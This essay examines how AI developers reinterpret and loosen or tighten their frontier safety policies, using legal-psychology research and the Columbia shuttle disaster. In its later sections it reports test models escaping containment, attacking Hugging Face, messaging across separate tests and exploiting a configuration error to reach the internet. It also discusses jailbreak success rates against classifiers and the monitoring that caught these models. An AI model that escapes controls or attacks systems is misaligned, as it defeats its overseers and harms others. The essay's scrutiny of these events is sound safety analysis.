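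One of Zhu's examples is an alternative to pausing that Anthropic introduced in version 2.0 of its policy. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company couldn't supply at once, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Elsewhere, the policy still included a promise to pause training. Anthropic said in the changelog that it was maintaining its commitment, but Zhu found no mention of the new alternative there.

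### Good reasons at convenient times

The change that most resembles rationalization came in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated its ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, complained that the company had weakened its requirements at the last minute. If Anthropic's security did not yet meet the older wording, the amendment let it release the model without a delay and without breaking its policy.

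The company's reasons still deserve an answer. It argued that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, so they added little to the risk of weapons misuse. For its AI research threshold, it was worried about AI systems sabotaging work from inside the company, which doesn't require theft. These arguments would have been just as good a year earlier, when nobody could have suspected that a launch had prompted them.

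Google DeepMind later moved the other way. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, the company's new security standard for misuse risks adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The two companies have different models and offices, so both could be right. But the contrast makes it harder to argue that experience showed insiders to be unimportant.

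Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research several times. Until February 2026, a model reached the first of the threshold's two levels if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Anthropic would then have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than the company liked.

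Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that level. As GovAI noted, Anthropic kept only the higher level, which concerns a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and no longer promised to make the case. In April, Anthropic chose the less demanding of two readings of the remaining threshold. In July, it added that the pace of progress must be double both the pace it would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace it had seen before. A model that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not count.

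Each of these steps made the threshold apply later. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, which it had found hard to define. The later wording fits that explanation, and the current text also counts the threshold as crossed if models could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost. Anthropic had also voluntarily published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage. Even so, a company that finds it increasingly hard to deny crossing a threshold, and then moves the threshold further away, is acting as a biased interpreter would.

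### Allowances for careless rivals

Within a year, all three companies revised their policies to take rivals' behaviour into account. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, OpenAI added one in April 2025, and Google DeepMind began letting comparisons with competitors inform its release decisions in September 2025.

OpenAI reasoned that a careless rival would raise the risk to the world and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The outside review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more favourable, because OpenAI would at least have to announce the change and share evidence, and because the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. The reviewer still did not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards above a rival's.

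The clause loosens the framework, but the drafters wrote it in advance and attached conditions to it, so successors who invoke it openly are doing what the text allows. It would be a stronger sign of bias if a company accepted thin evidence of a rival's carelessness when it wanted to release a model but demanded thorough evidence at other times.

### When successors made the rules stricter

In its first framework, OpenAI included a single sentence on misalignment, which called for dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start extremely dangerous tasks unless told to. The 2025 version requires safeguards against misalignment at the lower High level, before large-scale internal use. The reviewer called this much better, though still inadequate. Ten months later, OpenAI interpreted this provision narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex.

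The reviewer also described a loosening that probably changed little. The first framework promised that independent third parties would audit the test results, and OpenAI ignored the promise. The second provides for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, which the reviewer called "weaker but more honest". Someone comparing only the texts would count this as a loss of protection, even though the audits had never happened.

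Anthropic tightened its rules in 2026 mainly by including some internal models in its Risk Reports. A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, particularly if it helps build its successors. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to cover internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of its public ones. GovAI pointed out that no other leading developer explained its decisions about such models in this structured way. Version 3.1 also required Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model met the test.

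The promise has since become narrower. Version 3.1 covered every kind of risk with a threshold in the policy, including chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.4, Anthropic need only include an internal model in its reports if the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The changelog entries between the two versions don't mention this change, though anyone can find it by comparing the texts. There may be a good reason for it, since outsiders can't use an internal model to make weapons unless they steal it.

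These tightenings suggest that successors don't always weaken rules. But most of them either placed little burden on the company when it adopted them or required it to publish information rather than limit what it did. A better test of commercial bias would be a case where a company tightened a rule just before a release and then had to delay the release because of it.

Outsiders can't always tell why a developer changed its safety policy or whether the change affects its conduct. Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve developers and found that some had weakened their commitments without clear justification. In August 2025, for example, Elon Musk's xAI replaced firmer wording with a statement that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues accepted that such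 changes might reflect learning, or might affect only what a company discloses and not what it does, but they could not tell without published reasons.

### How a role changes a reading

Experiments can separate bias from honest learning because everyone receives the same evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, describes experiments based on a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Participants read 27 pages of material from the case and predicted what a judge would award, earning a bonus if they came within $5,000 of the real judge's figure. They then played the motorcyclist or the driver and tried to negotiate a settlement.

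When participants learned their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclist's side predicted an award about $18,600 higher than the driver's side did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Participants who knew their roles first seem to have interpreted the evidence differently as they read, and they could not easily undo that when the bonus gave them a reason to be neutral.

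Half the larger gap is about 0.09 of the full range of possible awards. If successors' bias were that small on the delegation model's 0-to-1 scale, a floor would hardly improve on free discretion. But these participants had held their roles for only minutes and had only a few dollars at stake. An executive who has worked on a model for a year and owns shares in the company probably has a larger bias.

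Experience doesn't remove the effect. Babcock and Loewenstein also reported a study of teachers' pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where unions and school boards each named the districts they considered comparable. Average salaries were $711 higher in the unions' chosen districts than in the boards'. Strikes were more common where the two sides' comparisons were further apart. AI companies make similar choices when they select a baseline for progress or a substitute for a missing test.

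Telling participants about the bias did little good, because they tended to expect it only from the other side. But asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. A company could copy this by having its interpreter write the best case for the stricter reading before choosing the looser one. It could also decide what unclear phrases mean before anyone sees the test results, just as the less biased participants read the file before they knew their roles.

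Joshua Furgeson, Linda Babcock and Peter Shane tested the same tendency in constitutional interpretation in *Do a Law's Policy Implications Affect Beliefs About Its Constitutionality?* (2008). They gave law students identical legal evidence about an invented tax law, but varied whether the law raised or lowered taxes. They also gave the students an incentive to choose the ruling the evidence best supported. Liberals were still more likely to strike down the law when it cut taxes, and conservatives when it raised them. The effect appeared even among students who believed their politics had not influenced their decision. A safety officer's sincere assurance that a launch did not affect her reading of a policy is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

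### Does looking for intent help?

Antonin Scalia hoped that a historical standard would restrain interpreters, but people also choose their standard. In *Behind the Mask of Method* (2008), Furgeson, Babcock and Shane found that the political views of people with legal training predicted how they thought judges should read the Constitution. Conservatives leaned towards its original meaning, and liberals towards broader approaches. If a company lets its interpreters consult wording, purpose or private intention, they can pick whichever gives the answer they want.

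In *An Original Look at Originalism* (2002), Robert Howard and Jeffrey Segal tested whether US Supreme Court justices were more likely to vote for a side that argued from the text of the law or from its framers' intent. They found almost no sign of this, even among justices who had publicly endorsed these methods. The justices' ideology predicted their votes much better.

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects an appeal to intent to restrain interpreters by itself. It is less damaging than it first appears, because a lawyer can argue from intent in almost any case, and justices may rightly ignore a poor argument. The Supreme Court also mostly takes hard cases, where the historical evidence is often divided. A clear record of what a policy's drafters meant might restrain an interpreter more than a lawyer's brief does.

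The most encouraging result, though on a different question, comes from *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (2010), for which Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani surveyed nearly 1,000 law students. Students' answers closely followed their policy preferences when they were asked whether a statute was ambiguous. This bias did not appear when they were asked whether ordinary readers of English would agree on the statute's meaning.

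The finding matters for AI companies because claiming that the wording is ambiguous is often the first step towards a looser reading. OpenAI, which made that claim in February 2026, could have asked a few dozen people with no stake in the release what the sentence required. The survey is better evidence for asking about public meaning than for asking about the drafters' intent, which Farnsworth and his colleagues did not test. It also showed less bias in deciding whether a text is ambiguous, but people could still be biased when they then choose between the readings.

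Professional training may help too. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave statutory problems to 253 judges, as well as to lawyers, law students and members of the public. They varied politically charged details that should have made no legal difference. Members of the public divided by cultural outlook, but judges with opposing outlooks mostly agreed with one another, and so did lawyers.

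Judges have years of practice setting such preferences aside, and colleagues who notice when they fail. People who interpret safety policies have no comparable tradition yet. The judges also had nothing to gain from either answer, while a safety officer may be deciding whether her own company can sell its product. None of these experiments tested safety staff, and ideology may distort judgment differently from money or loyalty to a team.

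### The foam that NASA learned to accept

Space Shuttle engineers, for example, worked under an old safety requirement for two decades. NASA's specification required a design that would not shed debris dangerous to the crew or vehicle during launch. A more specific clause allowed no debris from the critical zone of the external fuel tank, apart from normal wear as the surface heated up. The drafters clearly wanted to protect the orbiter's fragile heat shield.

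The shuttle broke the requirement on its first flight, in 1981, when debris damaged Columbia so badly that technicians had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that insulating foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable images.

NASA kept its requirement to prevent dangerous debris, but in practice came to treat it as a requirement to repair the tiles. Although engineers worked on the foam, each safe landing made further foam strikes look less alarming. Staff began to call them "in-family", meaning within the range of past experience, and treated the damage mainly as a maintenance problem between flights.

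In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the ramp where the shuttle's fuel tank joins the orbiter struck a booster rocket. Managers did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, and they let the deadline for studying it move to after Columbia's next launch. They cleared the following flight partly because foam had never caused a disaster. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's last mission, privately called that reasoning "lousy" while Columbia was in orbit.

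Foam from the same part of the tank had hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

Past success was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The investigators found six earlier flights on which foam had come off that ramp. If each loss had a probability $p$ of causing a disaster, the chance of six harmless losses was $(1-p)^6$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 39%. Six safe landings therefore could not rule out a risk that nobody would have knowingly accepted.

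The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the shuttle NASA lost in 1986. She called it the normalization of deviance. People accept a small departure from a standard, see no harm, and then judge the next departure against that one. This can happen without greed or bad faith. The board also described pressure to meet a February 2004 space station deadline, so we can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of the schedule in the Columbia case.

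Knowing the drafters' purpose did not protect the crew, because managers could launch without showing that they had met it. If NASA had needed to amend the clause before launching, someone would have had to write down what size of foam was safe, and engineers could have challenged that number.

Anthropic has handled departures from its rules more openly. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first RSP and judged that all posed minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some placeholder tasks, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and failed to design some tests around the required safety margin. It began tracking the gaps in technique and changed the policy in the other three cases, for instance by doubling the interval between tests to six months.

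Anthropic said that rushing tests made them worse, which is plausible. But standards also drift when a company changes a rule after breaking it harmlessly. Publishing each change helps only if somebody looks at the changes together, because a reader who compares each version only with the one before may miss how far the company has moved since 2023.

### Data that would measure the bias

A company could begin by logging every significant judgment about what its policy requires, including those where it chose the stricter reading. The log should record when staff first raised the question, the burden each reading would have imposed, and how close the model was to release.

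An outside panel could then read a sample of the old clauses and the technical evidence without knowing which company it was or what it had decided. If the company's readings were consistently looser than the panel's, the average gap would be a direct estimate of the company's bias. The panel might be too strict, since it loses nothing from a delay. Comparing cases with and without a pending release would partly correct for this, because any constant strictness on the panel's part would cancel out.

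The timing of changes could also show whether successors loosen rules because they have learned something or because they are under pressure. Successors who are only correcting mistakes should loosen rules that no model is close to triggering about as readily as rules that are about to apply, while biased successors should mostly loosen the second kind. The eleven revisions in the table are too few to test this, and many of them both loosen and tighten rules, but regulators could collect the individual changes from every developer.

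Knowing what happened after each rule was loosened would also help. If companies rarely had to restore a safeguard they had relaxed, and outside testers found no new weaknesses, then the drafters were probably too cautious. This evidence would build up slowly, and the Columbia shuttle disaster is a reason not to rely on a few years without an accident.

An experiment could give quicker answers. Researchers could recruit safety staff from several companies, show them the same unclear clause and test results, and tell half of them that a major release depended on the answer. They could also vary the instructions, asking some participants for the drafters' purpose, some for the meaning an ordinary reader would find, and some for the most sensible policy. If a pending release raised the share who chose the looser reading from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 95 people in each group to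 detect the difference four times out of five. Testing all three instructions with and without a release would take six groups, or roughly 570 people. Detecting whether one instruction halved the effect of the release would take many more, so researchers might have to start with lawyers and engineers from other safety-critical industries.

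## How well have the early provisions aged?

The more the drafters got wrong, the more reassessment can help and the more harm comes from staying faithful to their intent. Biased successors also do little harm if the rules they weaken were bad. Three years of experience have now tested some of the drafters' guesses about what models would be able to do, which safeguards companies could build and where the danger would come from.

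### Quick tests and a slow trial

The early policies relied on tests to show when a model had become dangerous. For biology, the quickest tests were written questions about laboratory methods and weapons-related knowledge. By the time Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests it could devise, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either, because someone who gets good answers from a chatbot may still fail at the laboratory work.

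An example with made-up numbers shows why a test can stop being useful in this way. Suppose that 99% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones pass a test, and that assessors think a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. If it passes, they should raise that estimate to only about 31%. If it fails, they should lower it to about 8%, so the test can help show that a model is harmless but does little to show that one is dangerous.

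Anthropic's policy handled this better than one might expect. On 22 May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, as it had for every earlier model, although it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed it. In one of the company's trials, people with only the internet averaged 25% for a written plan to acquire a biological weapon, while people who also used Opus 4 averaged 63%. The trial did not test whether anyone could carry out the plans.

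Anthropic then supported a larger trial in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025 and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants attempted five tasks, such as growing cells, which together stood in for the more dangerous work of producing a virus. The investigators registered their plan in advance and did not know which group each participant was in.

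Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the main workflow. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. When the investigators pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

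The result is reassuring about complete novices using the models of mid-2025, but less so than the headline suggests. So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size would have detected a true doubling of the completion rate only about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also pointed out that such studies take so long that stronger models are available before the results are. The threshold was whether a model could "significantly" help people with basic training, and nobody had quantified "significantly". If the drafters had said whether 1.4 times counts, the trial would at least have had a defined effect to test for.

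This ambiguity was part of Anthropic's case for abandoning the old structure. It is a good argument against expecting a clear warning, but a weaker one against the drafters' purpose, since the company applied the ASL-3 safeguards under the same uncertainty and still released the model. The uncertainty became intolerable only at the higher levels, where caution meant pausing.

### One safeguard that worked and one that nobody can build

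The drafters also guessed at which protections would be feasible. For ASL-3, they wanted a model to withstand determined attempts at jailbreaking, which looked very hard in 2023. Anthropic mainly addressed this with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' prompts and the model's answers and block material that could help with weapons. In a test the company published in early 2025, 86% of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts succeeded against an unprotected model, compared with 4.4% against one with classifiers.

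When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of the protection, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a single method that worked on every question. The protection also increased the computing power needed to run the model by almost 24%. A year later, Anthropic reported a new version that added about 1%. A successor who judged the requirement by this overhead in early 2025 could reasonably have called it excessive, but would have been wrong within twelve months. Karnofsky credited the RSP with getting this work done, so keeping the rule was partly responsible for the reduction.

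Security against theft turned out differently. RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defined five levels of protection by the attackers each should stop.

| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
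| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | $1 billion |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is closest to RAND's level 3, though since May 2025 it has excluded some of the insiders RAND included as threats. Anthropic met the standard with more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to a model's weights. RAND thought level 5, which it judged impossible for now, would probably require help from national security agencies.

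A company can't be blamed for failing to do the impossible, but it can be asked why it promised to pause until it had done so. RAND published its assessment several months before Anthropic adopted version 2.0 of the RSP, which kept that promise, so the drafters could have known the requirement was impossible to meet. That doesn't make its purpose foolish. If a state would spend a billion dollars to steal a model, most people would want it protected, and a rule requiring the company to wait until it can protect the model still makes sense to them, even if the company dislikes it.

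### Risks the drafters missed

The drafters did worse at predicting where and when danger would appear. Anthropic had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for hacking, the ability that held back its Mythos models in 2026. OpenAI had a hacking threshold from the start, but in 2023 it paid little attention to what a model might do without a malicious user. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the first version's single sentence on the subject "extremely frustrating".

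The 2025 version tied its misalignment safeguards to deployment, including large-scale internal use. OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so they were not deployed in the ordinary sense. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model that escaped.

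Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit corporation, collected earlier warnings from the company's disclosures. As early as May, staff saw agents from supposedly separate tests exchanging messages. In late June, responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company patched a server that the agents had crashed on 4 July, and resumed the tests three days later.

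Tests before release also missed some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published a day before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, describes how it gave a limited number of staff access to a model built to work for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI withdrew access and wrote new tests based on those failures.

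None of this discredits the drafters' aims. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had been using on its released products and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the drafters chose adequate protections but required them too late, at release rather than during testing. The misalignment rule was meant to keep a skilled hacking model from evading its restraints, and that purpose would have given successors a reason to apply the rule to tests as well, which the wording alone did not. Where a threshold is missing because nobody wrote about the danger, successors have no original purpose to consult.

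### Was Astra's development halted?

OpenAI's duty to halt development until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level is the only provision this severe that any of these companies has had to apply. The company's posts from August and September 2026 show fairly clearly what it stopped.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Research use of its most advanced models in runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet; for two weeks, some training, including some of Astra's | A restricted way of running code, restored "fairly quickly" |
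| 7 August: Critical level not ruled out | Astra activities that lacked the new security controls | Astra activities that had them |
| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run; many Astra and cybersecurity workloads | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 28 August | Some small experimental runs | The largest run, under new requirements |
| 1 September: Critical level confirmed | Some small experimental runs | Preparations for release two days later |

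OpenAI therefore never halted all development of Astra. It came closest with the two-week pause, which it described in September as a response to the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra had no part. OpenAI also held the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, and restarted it four days before declaring Astra Critical. That hold lasted at least ten days, and longer if it began before OpenAI announced it.

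The safeguards arrived in stages. On 7 August OpenAI listed measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August it added that, in its research systems, activity that looked like a serious breach would trigger a page to the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI came closest to a Critical standard on 1 September, when it wrote that it had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, during development as well as after release.

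### Does that fit the rule?

OpenAI has a respectable technical argument that its duty to halt never applied. The duty covers a model that has reached the Critical level, and on 7 August the company had only failed to rule this out. For models that it forecasts will reach that level, the framework requires additional safeguards, which OpenAI was adding. By the time it made the finding, it had already specified safeguards.

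The defence would let a company keep training for as long as it keeps investigating, because the duty would start only with a formal finding. But a threshold describes what a model can do, and Astra had its capabilities before OpenAI finished assessing them. OpenAI had taken a more cautious approach in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. With Astra, the same approach would have required a halt on 7 August, unless the list of controls published that day already counted as specifying a Critical standard.

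OpenAI may have met the framework's requirement, which is only that it has "specified" the safeguards. The framework doesn't set out who must approve them, how detailed they must be or whether anyone outside should see them. Under a literal reading, a company could stop work, write a list of safeguards and resume the same day. A separate passage is more demanding, since it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risks during development, and a list can't do that until someone puts it into effect. OpenAI tried to satisfy this second requirement by pausing whatever didn't yet meet the new controls.

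Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising these measures only when it needed them. The objection is only partly fair. The drafters wrote a halt into the rule because they didn't yet know what a Critical standard should contain, so they must have accepted that someone might have to work it out after the model existed. But they also wrote that they expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and OpenAI didn't. The campaign noted that the framework, by then 17 months old, commits OpenAI to a review at least once a year. OpenAI may have met that commitment by reviewing the framework and leaving it unchanged, but a review that overlooked the missing Critical standard would have been inadequate.

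The rule's purpose is easier to establish than the meaning of its wording, because the framework explains the danger alongside the rule. One person could use a Critical model to cause a catastrophe, or the model could be turned against military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own. Halting work that lacks the new controls addresses those dangers. It may do so better than stopping everything, which would also have stopped the evaluations from which OpenAI learned how dangerous Astra was. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

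Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the controls were good enough. OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56% of them when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. On 20 September, monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it closed the gap. So the barriers had a flaw less than three weeks after OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient, but the monitoring behind them worked.

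During the second pause, OpenAI came much closer to halting development than it had in August. The pause lasted eleven days and did no visible harm to the company, which released more models that autumn. A full halt in August would have been disruptive, and a longer one more so, but it was evidently possible.

On balance, OpenAI followed the purpose of its rule fairly well but its wording only loosely. Under a rebuttable presumption, it should have amended the rule on 7 August to say which work could continue and under what controls, and explained why this protected people as well as a complete halt would have. It had most of the explanation ready, since it published much of it over the next three and a half weeks.

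### What the rewriting has changed

In August, Axios reported that most of the framework OpenAI was rewriting dated from 2023. The framework's description of advanced hacking ability has held up better than most AI forecasts from that year, though its age is usually taken as a criticism. The 2023 drafters described a kind of hacking that no model was then close to, and their successors recognised it when Astra became capable of it. In the assessments that led to that finding, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

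The tests became outdated sooner than the threshold did. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, so the test could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI also worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, and built a replacement from 20 more recently published flaws. OpenAI (2026) recorded in the log of its Astra system card that it had updated some of the alignment tests by 22 September, less than three weeks after the release.

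OpenAI has so far published more about the direction of its rewriting than about the new text. In late September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that the company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hoped these documents would one day be as good as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which argue from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. It was still "working on a framework" to codify the practice. By November, EconoTimes reported, models and their safeguards had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The company had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its standards.

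These changes move the checks earlier. Under the 2025 framework, a model's rating decides what OpenAI must do, and for most dangers the duty begins at deployment, whereas the newer practice requires a justification for the training run itself. OpenAI still used the old ratings in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement. No published revision appears to have settled what will happen to the duty to halt. The company's separate framework for its legal obligations has no such duty, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, so if the rewrite drops the duty, nothing in OpenAI's published rules will replace it.

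### Three findings that people run together

When successors say that a provision is out of date, they may mean that its purpose no longer makes sense. Suppose a developer has promised to guard the weights of an old model, and anyone can now download an equally capable one for free. A thief would gain nothing, so the guards protect nobody. Drafters who wanted to prevent misuse would have no reason to insist on the guards, but a rule of strict fidelity to each provision's purpose could keep the company paying for them until someone amended the provision.

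More often, a provision's purpose is still sound but its threshold or measure is outdated. The clearest examples are the quick biology tests, the hacking test that Astra saturated, and the rule that tied misalignment safeguards to deployment. Being faithful to the purpose of these provisions means replacing them, and a company that kept using a test every model passes would be betraying the drafters.

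An old baseline can still be useful, however. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help people could get from the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic has set a baseline at 2023. A fixed baseline stops a company from judging each new model only against the previous one.

Other provisions still work but are burdensome. Besides the computing overhead of its new monitoring, OpenAI reported that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The company also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt other people's legitimate work at first, including the work of people defending computer systems. These are reasons to look for a less burdensome safeguard, or to argue openly that this one doesn't justify the burden, but they are not evidence that the drafters misunderstood the danger.

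An early provision is evidence against following the drafters' purpose only if that purpose no longer makes sense, and the first three years have produced few examples. The best candidate is a minor one from 2025, when OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" risk levels, saying they had played no part in its work. Even that explanation needs checking, because Fortune noted that "medium" had been the highest risk at which the company would release a model. OpenAI replaced that limit with a requirement to sufficiently minimize the risk, which may or may not be as strict, depending on who applies it.

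The early provisions were often badly designed, as Karnofsky argued about first versions in general, but if a provision's purpose is sensible, a bad design is a reason to redesign it. Following the drafters' intent does have a limit, because the drafters missed some threats. Anthropic could not have learned from that intent what to do about hacking, and a company whose staff relied only on it would have been unprepared for 2026.

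### Evidence that would sort the disputed cases

Successors have an interest in calling an expensive provision obsolete. A simple check is to ask whether they would still want to drop it if it cost nothing. Nobody would object to free monitoring, so the objection to monitoring is about cost. But many people would object to a biology test that every model passes even if it were free, because it gives false comfort or no information.

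Answers to that question are only opinions, and each finding also needs evidence of its own.

| Claim about a provision | Evidence that would support it | What the drafters' purpose then asks of successors |
|---|---|---|
| Its purpose no longer makes sense | The people it protected are equally exposed, or equally safe, without it | Repeal it |
| Its measure is outdated | Results no longer predict those of slower, more realistic studies | Find a better measure that protects at least as much |
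| It is sound but costly | It stops attacks in independent tests, and its costs are on record | Keep it, or amend it openly and defend the trade |

For biology, researchers could rerun the laboratory trial with each major generation of models and check whether the models that do best on quick tests also help novices most. That would require larger groups, or tasks that more novices can finish, since nine successes among 153 people are too few to show most differences between groups. Developers could also give researchers access to models before release, so that the results would apply to models people were about to use.

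OpenAI's old category for persuasion is more contested. In 2023 the company set a Critical threshold for a model that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interests. It dropped the category in 2025 because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed, and a model that met the old threshold could surely cause harm on that scale. OpenAI also argued that society has to deal with persuasion, which may be true, but the company could still test for it. Experiments on whether models can get people to act against their own interests, and not just change their survey answers, would show whether the danger was remote or only hard to measure.

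Anthropic's promise to pause is the hardest provision to judge. If a pause by one careful company lowers the total danger, the promise was sound, though it required a sacrifice. If a pause raises the danger by giving careless rivals the lead, the promise defeated its own purpose, and the company was right to say so. Both sides have argued this mostly from first principles, but the pauses of 2026 offer some evidence. Outsiders can examine what other developers did while OpenAI held back its training in August and September, and what they do while Anthropic holds back its releases. They could compare release dates, the safeguards on released models, and whether any rival cited the pause as a reason to slow down or hurry. Companies plan releases months ahead, so a few weeks may be too short to show an effect, and the halt Anthropic began in November will be more informative the longer it lasts.
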